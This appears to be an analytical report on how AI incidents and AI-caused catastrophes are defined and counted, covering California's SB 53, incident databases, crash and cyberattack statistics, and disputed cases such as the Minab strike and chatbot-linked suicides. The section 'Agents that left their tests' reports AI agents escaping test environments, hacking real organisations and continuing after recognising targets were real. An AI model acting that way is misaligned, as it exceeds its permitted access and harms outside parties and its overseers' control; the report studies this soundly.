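| Model works unsupervised, and 30 people die in each of four separate attacks | Unclear | Unclear | Probably within 10 days of each |

In the second version, the company would also have to alert a suitable authority in either state within 24 hours if the attack still threatened lives. The third version is unclear because the four attacks together kill the same 120 people, but none of them reaches the threshold of 50. The definition of a critical incident includes "harm" from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but does not explain whether this harm must itself reach the threshold. The Business Software Alliance noticed this ambiguity in a draft in 2025, and it remains in the enacted version.

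### Should a law name so few causes?

The best argument for a short list, as for narrow threat models in general, is that companies can test for the listed dangers before anyone gets hurt. A law that covered every harmful decision involving AI advice would also require companies to report events they never see, because customers often run AI models inside their own systems. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies made a similar point about developers who do not control the system in which an incident happens. The Business Software Alliance added that vague definitions lead companies to report too much, which could make the serious cases harder to find.

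The committee's September analysis defends the listed acts on different grounds. It argues that each used to require expert knowledge, and it cites the governor's expert group, which advised focusing on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. This is a good reason to include weapons and hacking but a weaker one to leave out bad advice, because advice from AI can also pose risks that search engines did not. For example, a cabinet with ten minutes to decide might rely on an AI summary of a neighbour's troop movements.

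The concern about burden was also stronger for SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents, follow their own frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. California both lightened the duties and narrowed the definition, although lighter duties would have made a broad definition less burdensome.

Critics of a narrow list can point out that governments have some of the most lethal uses for AI, yet California excludes lawful federal activity and the EU excludes military systems. A defender would reply that a US state has little authority over the armed forces, and that the EU leaves national security to its member countries. But a state could still ask a company to assess how its model might mislead a military customer, which would regulate the company's analysis of its product without restricting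 what the army does.

These laws are harder to fault for leaving out wars over AI. If a government bombed its rival's data centres, an AI company would have nothing to report that wasn't already public, and treaties or direct talks between the two governments would do more to prevent the bombing than incident reports to California officials.

Cumulative harm is a more serious omission. Kasirzadeh argues that problems such as lost jobs, concentrated markets and weakened institutions become catastrophic by making one another worse. Defenders can argue that legislators should deal with these problems in separate laws, each with its own experts. That would probably produce better rules for each problem, but it would not require anyone to assess them together. California's annual summary won't assess them together either, and it could accurately record no critical safety incidents in a year when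 AI advice had helped to start a war.

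## What counts of AI incidents and deaths record

Public databases of AI incidents use much broader criteria than these laws. An incident can be a fatal crash, a forged photograph or an invented quotation in a court filing. The largest databases have thousands of entries and the totals keep rising, but how to interpret the increase depends on how the databases find and select events.

### How an event gets in

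The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to record. They look for an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system is "implicated". Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the system must have played an important part in the chain of events, but need not be the only or main cause. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI. A system that changed only trivial details, such as the exact pattern in which a house burned, is not implicated. Both malfunctions and deliberate misuse can qualify.

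The test excludes events in which AI is only incidental. If a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because of ordinary access controls, the leak doesn't count. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on doesn't count either, nor does a service outage without serious consequences. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the injury. Editors can record a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not one that detects the fault and shuts itself down. Better built-in safeguards could therefore reduce the number of recorded near harms even if faults stayed just as common.

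Each record covers one event, however many articles report it and however many victims it has. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the database with 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports. A deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, which reportedly involved an AI targeting system, is one record, and so is a fake Facebook poster announcing the death of an Indian actor.

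Record numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Both figures may change because, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), editors keep adding events to past years.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates AI incidents from hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The definition of an incident sets no limit on how indirect the link can be, so it might cover a war over AI.

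The OECD's monitor finds its events automatically. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An article that appears more than four days after an event will probably be recorded as a separate event. A crash, the lawsuit over it and the verdict could therefore become three entries, whereas the AI Incident Database would normally put all three in one record.

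The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, a total of 14,530, according to Mengesha and colleagues. By mid-November it listed about 19,051, nearly a third more. Some of the increase may come from older events, which the OECD has been reclassifying with its current method. The monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

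The monitor's entries for 13 and 14 November show how broad its rule is. Its software labelled a failed voice-cloning scam in Greece an incident, although the targeted couple lost no money. It also labelled a Microsoft outage an incident, although the company denied that AI caused it. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons count as a hazard. Another entry covers a summit in Dublin where Geoffrey Hinton and other experts warned that superintelligent AI could threaten human survival, and this entry adds as much to the total as one recording a death.

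CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a stricter test. Its definition, given in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system. The war that followed a faulty AI summary would pass the OECD's test, but it might fail CSET's if coders took "direct" literally, because ministers decided to go to war. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has applied CSET's categories to the full database, so there is no comparable total.

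The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. Adding the two totals would therefore count the same events twice. The model labels the main cause of each incident as AI, human or other, and the harm as intentional, unintentional or other.

An earlier set of these labels on the AI Incident Database attributed 699 incidents mainly to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to something else. The 699 may include cases where a person directed the AI rather than the AI acting autonomously, because the definition of AI as a cause includes "generating harmful content", which could cover a fake video that a fraudster ordered. At least 127 of the 699 were also labelled intentional, since 416 incidents in the set were intentional and only 289 had a main cause other than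 AI.

The tracker now labels about half of all incidents intentional, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The shares labelled intentional and human-caused both rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and fraud and scams made up a growing share of incidents.

| Count | What admits an event | What it counts | Latest total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | AI is implicated in alleged harm or near harm | Events | Record 1618, end of July 2026 | 233 incidents in 2024, 362 in 2025 |
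| OECD monitor | AI led to harm, directly or indirectly, or plausibly could | Clusters of news articles | About 19,051, mid-November 2026 | From 14,530 in spring 2026 |
| MIT tracker | The event is in the AI Incident Database | The same events, sorted by cause and harm | 1,600 in 2026 | Follows the database |
| CSET categories | Harm has a direct link to an AI system | Events in the AI Incident Database | None for the whole database | None |

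None of these totals is a number of victims.

### Whether coders agree on the cause

The few studies of agreement between coders suggest that harm is easier to classify than cause. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children and compared researchers' independent answers on a random sample of 150. After correcting for chance, agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on the failure mode (what went wrong). In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues found that annotators using CSET's categories also differed, and that editors could reduce the variation but not remove it.

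Mengesha and colleagues tested a simpler judgement, whether an incident matched a written description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of human raters averaged 0.56 for injuries involving automated vehicles and 0.68 for harmful chatbot conversations. A language model agreed with the humans slightly better than they agreed with one another, at 0.69 and 0.81. Each topic had only three or four raters, so the difference means little.

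It is unclear how reliable the MIT tracker's labels are. Its main page says that a systematic validation study is not yet complete. Another page says that the model's labels match expert consensus about as well as two experts' labels match each other, and that an article is forthcoming. That result is hard to judge without knowing how often two experts agree. None of these studies measured how often coders given the same events agreed on the but-for question itself.

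### Crashes within thirty seconds

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required certain companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, whether or not the technology caused the crash. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the rule for automated vehicles requires that the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The crash must also meet a condition such as a death, a trip to hospital, an opened airbag, a tow-away, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or a specified amount of property damage.

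Companies have to report these crashes regardless of who is at fault. If a lorry hits the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and an airbag opens, the company has to report it, even though a human driver in the same place would have been hit too. Because of the 30-second window, a company also can't avoid a report on the grounds that its system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The rule is easy to apply because a vehicle's log can show when the system was on.

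The crash-reporting rule doesn't cover harm that happens without a crash. The AI Incident Database records a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, but there was no collision to report. The rule also doesn't cover a crash if the driver switched off the driver assistance a minute earlier, even if months of relying on it had made him less attentive.

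The regulator's records show 537 qualifying incidents with automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. Several companies can report the same crash, so these totals are not exact counts of crashes, and they don't measure how many people were hurt. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that automated vehicles covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 even though the number of incidents nearly doubled.

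Their mileage figure for 2025 is rough, because nobody publishes a full total. They scaled up Waymo's mileage using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one estimate gives a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5 incidents per million miles, depending on which is used. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the fall probably doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

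A lower rate than last year's doesn't show whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own comparison, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. If those drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 18, and crash reports don't record the 82 that didn't happen.

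The Waymo comparison estimates the effect of driverless cars on crashes, using human driving as the baseline, so nobody has to decide who was at fault in each crash. The estimate is reliable only if the two sets of figures are comparable. City streets at noon and rural roads at midnight have different crash rates, and people often don't report minor collisions, so analysts have to adjust the human figures first. Waymo also did the analysis itself. The result applies to its driverless cars and is weak evidence about driver assistance, where a person and a machine share the driving.

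### Attacks by people who use AI

Counts of AI-enabled cyberattacks have no equivalent of the 30-second rule. In 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to groups that used AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as an AI user, and that it included Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn.

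Even with better evidence about the groups, the counting rule would still include attacks that would have succeeded without AI. Suppose ten gangs each carry out 100 attacks. Eight of the gangs use AI, perhaps to translate ransom notes, but only five of each gang's attacks would have failed without it. Counting every attack by a group that uses AI gives 800 of the 1,000 attacks, or 80%, while the but-for test gives 40, or 4%.

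Fraud statistics show how much the choice of counting rule can matter. Mengesha and colleagues report that about 4,400 of the investment fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, while about 62,000 involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The second count is about 14 times the first, and neither measures how many victims would have kept their money if the fraudsters had not used AI.

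Mengesha and colleagues also tried to measure AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. They counted any attack in which AI was used in support, and concluded that this now describes practically all sophisticated attacks on the industry. Under so broad a rule, a count of AI-enabled attacks differs little from a count of all sophisticated attacks. In Verizon's data, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the year to October 2024 and the year to October 2025, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size. Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as unknown, which seems right.

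The evidence that attackers use AI is much stronger than the evidence that their attacks depend on it. Verizon's 2026 report drew on Anthropic's data about 793 people or groups that had broken Anthropic's rules. The median person or group had asked for help with about 15 attack techniques, but Verizon judged that AI mainly automated and scaled up methods that were already well documented.

Two reports from autumn 2026 suggest that the effect has since grown. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns of "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security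 practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This is an expert judgement about what AI contributes, with a plausible mechanism, but it does not establish how many of the attacks would have failed, or never started, without AI.

Japan's privacy regulator counts reported breaches, but their link to AI is weaker. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. At the spring rate, it would have received about 100 in 16 days, so there were at least 700 more than expected. This is close to what epidemiologists call an excess, and it would measure AI's effect if nothing else had changed. But organisations report breaches whether or not the attacker used AI, and a single flaw in widely used software can lead to hundreds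 of reports. AI probably played a part in many of the breaches, but it is impossible to tell how many from the count alone.

### Why the totals rise

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm has to pass six steps to enter a database. Somebody has to detect it, recognise AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the people who run the database have to find it and decide that it fits their definition. If 70% of the harms that reached each step passed it, about 12% of all harms would enter the database. If that rate rose to 80% at every step, perhaps because journalists had become more interested in AI, about 26% would, and the number of recorded incidents would more than double with no change in harm.

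The number of records also depends on what editors choose to look for. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, regularly summarizes new records in *AI Incident Roundup*. His 2025 roundup covers 101 records from August to October 2025, and his February 2026 roundup covers 108 from the next three months. The editors added 148 between May and July 2026, an increase that partly reflects a search for older cases. Atherton explains in the August 2026 roundup that he looked for older cases in Kosovo after reading about fake election videos there. At least 15 of the new records came from Kosovo, and others in the batch have incident dates as far back as 2020.

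The totals also rise as AI spreads, because more people using chatbots means more harmful conversations even if each conversation becomes safer. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support over either. The table gives their results for the same harm from several sources.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
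| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harmful conversations those records describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
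| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% |

Nearly all of the increase in the second row comes from two records that summarise large numbers of conversations. The estimates in the last three rows are uncertain because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other companies' chatbots. If they are roughly right, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds while the risk per conversation nearly halved, a drop that the incident counts would not have shown.

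No row in the table gives the number of deaths AI caused. A record that someone confided in a chatbot before a suicide doesn't show whether that person would have lived without the chatbot. People a chatbot persuaded to get help rarely appear in any record, so the databases can't show the net effect on deaths either.

The OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall without AI getting safer, for example if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits.

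### From small harms to catastrophes

Counting minor incidents, such as fake celebrity adverts, does little to help estimate the chance that an AI system will start a war. Even counts of serious incidents would be a poor guide if small and large harms have different causes, as they did in the imagined futures, where AI's share of catastrophes rose with the number of deaths needed to count as one.

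The absence of catastrophes from the record is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, spread evenly over the years, the chance of getting through any ten years without one is about 99%. If the chance by 2100 is 50%, the ten-year figure is still about 91%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which estimate was right, and even less if most of the danger came from systems that nobody had built yet.

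Databases also record some routes to catastrophe less well than others. Autonomous action and misuse often produce a visible event, but a government that went to war over a faulty AI summary might keep the summary secret. A slow decay of diplomacy would include no single event to record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a general pattern without identifiable events as an "issue", which is left out of the incident count. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", but the organisation's monitor depends on news coverage, and Mengesha and colleagues find that news-based databases under-represent slow and diffuse harm.

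We could probably learn more about catastrophes from near misses than from scams, because near misses can show how close a dangerous system came to serious harm and what stopped it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries record near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

### What would show AI's effect

Incident records are still useful for other purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists preventing repeats, discovering new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance. A single well-documented case can be enough for the first two. If a chatbot hands control of an account to a stranger, other companies can check their own chatbots for the same fault without knowing how common it is. Databases can also give a minimum count for some harms if researchers remove duplicates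 and check the reports.

To estimate AI's effect, someone would also have to record how often people use a system, how often harm follows, and how often the same harm happens in similar situations without AI. Records of individual events would have to include the evidence for each causal test. For a decision based on AI advice, that evidence is what the system said, whether the decision-makers treated it as a reason for their choice, and what other information they had. Each record would also need the number of people hurt and the version of the system, because a product can keep its name while its model changes.

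AI's effect on deliberate attacks is harder still to measure, because AI can change how many people try. Suppose that without AI, criminals would make 4,000 attempts to break into hospitals in a year and succeed in 2% of them, causing 80 breaches. With AI, they make 10,000 attempts and succeed in 3%, causing 300. A database that records every breach involving AI would show 300. Someone comparing only the success rates would attribute 100 breaches to AI, one for every hundred attempts. AI actually caused 220 additional breaches. Calculating that figure requires the number of attempts, including failed ones that hospitals may never notice and criminals have no reason to report.

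## Disputed cases under each definition

Four recent, well-documented events can show how the causal tests work outside invented examples: a missile strike on a school, suicides after conversations with chatbots, AI agents that hacked outside organisations during tests, and a fall in share prices. A single event can't be used to measure AI's overall effect, and all four are tiny compared with the imagined war of 2040, but people argue about their causes in much the same way.

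### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Another UN document cited information that at least 168 people died.

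The US military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets, and cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Maven also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

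The school was on the same block as buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, but US records did not reflect the change. According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and officials thought an AI error was unlikely.

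Accounts differ on what happened between the outdated record and the launch. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and said the compound had probably been on a target list for years, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Comparing old and new satellite pictures, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school, and Albergotti argues AI would have been unlikely to miss it.

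According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's October investigation, people involved in the military's internal review said that Maven took the mislabelled site from the records and recommended it for attack on the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts.

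Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

None of these accounts describes autonomous action, since nobody claims that Maven launched the missiles. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that under US doctrine commanders decide whether to strike. The strike would count as misuse only if someone had used Maven against a building they knew was a school. The UN mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the press accounts describe carelessness, including a missed note that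 the site was a school.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven was a contributing tool. The two main accounts could both be true, because analysts could have left the wrong label in the records and Maven could then have passed it on. Wright's test for decisions depends mainly on whether the people who approved the strike counted Maven's recommendation as a reason to strike, as staff who trusted the system too much probably did.

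The but-for test is harder to apply. Planners working by hand from the same records might well have chosen the same site. But they would have worked more slowly, and might have reached Minab days later, when families were keeping their children at home. In that case, the school would have been empty without Maven's speed, even though the mistake in the records was human. The result also depends on the baseline. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps. Compared with a military that already did this, the US forces at Minab had too little AI, or the wrong kind.

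The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this. Members of Congress asked for them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Egypt Independent reported that by early July analysts had not begun a standard intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike immediately. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to publish the findings. They were still unpublished on 26 November, after the elections, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

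### Suicides after conversations with chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They say that he first used ChatGPT for help with homework, that he came to treat it as his closest confidant and withdrew from his family, and that it eventually helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

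The Raines allege that OpenAI designed a product that remembered personal details, agreed with its users and kept them talking, and that a death like Adam's was a foreseeable result. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged part of the mechanism when it wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI's reply to the court in November 2025 disputed causation in two ways. First, OpenAI said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This is an argument against but-for causation, because it implies that he might have died anyway. Second, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. This is closer to an argument about proximate cause. OpenAI also used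 "misuse" to mean breaking a company's rules, which is much broader than deliberately using AI to do harm.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the causal chain, except when the defendant's conduct left the person unable to control the impulse. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a distressed 16-year-old's decision was probably not free and informed enough to break the chain, especially if the product helped shape his beliefs about his options.

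In California, juries in negligence cases usually consider whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. For most cases, the state's standard jury instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A family may therefore still have to meet the but-for test, although "substantial factor" sounds looser.

More suits have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother claims that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* refers to "mounting litigation". In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened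 his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt.

His illness doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a cause, because the attempt may have required both the illness and the conversations, just as the heart attack in the epidemiologists' example may have required both smoking and the contraceptive pill. But the number of lawsuits or incident records doesn't measure how many deaths the chatbot caused.

Good statistics would not necessarily help the families. Suppose that among users with similar histories, 3 in 10,000 would die in a year without such conversations and 5 in 10,000 with them. The conversations then account for 40% of the deaths. A civil court normally has to find that causation is more likely than not, so if it had only these figures it would reject every family's claim, including those where the chatbot had made the difference. Chat logs can change the result because they may show whether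 a person's plans began with the chatbot or were complete before the first message.

Megan Garcia sued another company, Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. A judge at that point assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided the question.

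These deaths are also hard to classify by route. If the chatbot's words were one influence on a person's own decision, the chatbot was a contributing tool. If it encouraged someone who would not otherwise have acted, the encouragement looks more like a harmful action by the AI itself. The families' allegations come close to describing autonomous action, although in every case a person carried out the final act.

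### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests ran with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had escaped this environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes agents using an improvised message board to share discoveries and divide up work. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

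Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were instructed to attack a fictional target and told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and the OECD monitor's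 entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), also attributes it to a misconfiguration.

Anthropic's description fits the start of these runs better than the end. In Shah and colleagues' terms, a model that attacks a real company because people told it everything was simulated has made a mistake. But the oldest of the three models continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the system was real. The second noted that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

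Both companies' incidents count as autonomous action because nobody had asked the models to hack these organisations, although people had asked them to hack something. The but-for test gives the same result, because there is no sign that anyone else was about to carry out the same attacks.

Human failures were also necessary. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, such oversights don't break the causal chain, because nobody freely chose the harm. These cases don't count as catastrophes because they were too small. The agents took credentials and some private data, and neither company reported that anyone was hurt.

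The European Commission has been looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The Commission is also examining an incident in May in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website, according to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, though officially it was still assessing the companies' replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

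The companies may not have broken any applicable rule. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, which favours the companies. But if the exemption still covered an escape, the law would protect outsiders least when a developer's containment was worst. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption may also fit some models better than others, since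 OpenAI distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol in its first disclosure from a more capable model that it described as pre-release.

### A trillion dollars of market value

Technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value on 27 January 2025, a fall that some forecasting questions failed to exclude. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well as some of the best American ones. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

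The loss came entirely from investors' decisions to sell. But R1 still passes the but-for test, at least for the timing, because there is no other good explanation for such a large fall that Monday.

The result changes if the baseline is a world without AI, because Nvidia's shares would never have been worth so much and there would have been far less value to lose. AI in general was responsible for much of the shares' earlier gain, while one AI model was responsible for the sudden loss. Beliefs about R1 also mattered separately from the model itself. The $6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments, and investors who took it for the full development cost may have sold more than they otherwise would have. Although R1 existed, this resembles the case of the government that bluffs about tracking submarines.

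The amount of harm is also debatable. A fall in share prices does not destroy factories, and cheaper AI benefits its users. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day and passed their earlier peak within months. Investors who sold at the bottom lost money, but some of it went to those who bought from them.

This is a good reason to exclude share prices from a definition of AI catastrophe, as California does, but a poor reason to exclude harm caused by people's reactions to AI. A government that bombed a rival's data centres would also be reacting to AI, and the deaths it caused would be permanent, unlike a temporary fall in share prices.

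### Who holds the evidence

In three of the four cases, an organisation that may be at fault holds much of the evidence. The exception is Nvidia, whose share price is public. The Pentagon has Maven's records. OpenAI has Adam Raine's conversations and filed transcripts with the court under seal, although his parents found many of the conversations on his phone.

The agent escapes have had more outside scrutiny. In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on pressure for a fuller explanation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the two documents that followed in August, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days working at OpenAI for the independent analysis, *Brief independent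 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This is far more access than the Pentagon has allowed, though six days is short for an incident whose origins went back to May.

Sometimes the public would not know there was a case to judge. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected the break-in before Anthropic told them. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, perhaps nobody would have found out.

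Missing evidence has different effects under different rules. A plaintiff who can't get the logs may lose, because plaintiffs bear the burden of proof. An incident database can record the same event based on an allegation. A forecasting panel that needs an 80% majority would probably resolve the question as no. The Minab strike could therefore count as an AI incident in a database but not as an AI-caused disaster in a forecasting tournament, even if no one disputes the known facts.

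### Who people blame

Even with complete evidence, people may divide blame unevenly between humans and machines. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system often takes the blame for its failures, even if the operator had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

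One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. Investigators emphasised the operators' mistake, but the panel had misled them.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that found a similar bias. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

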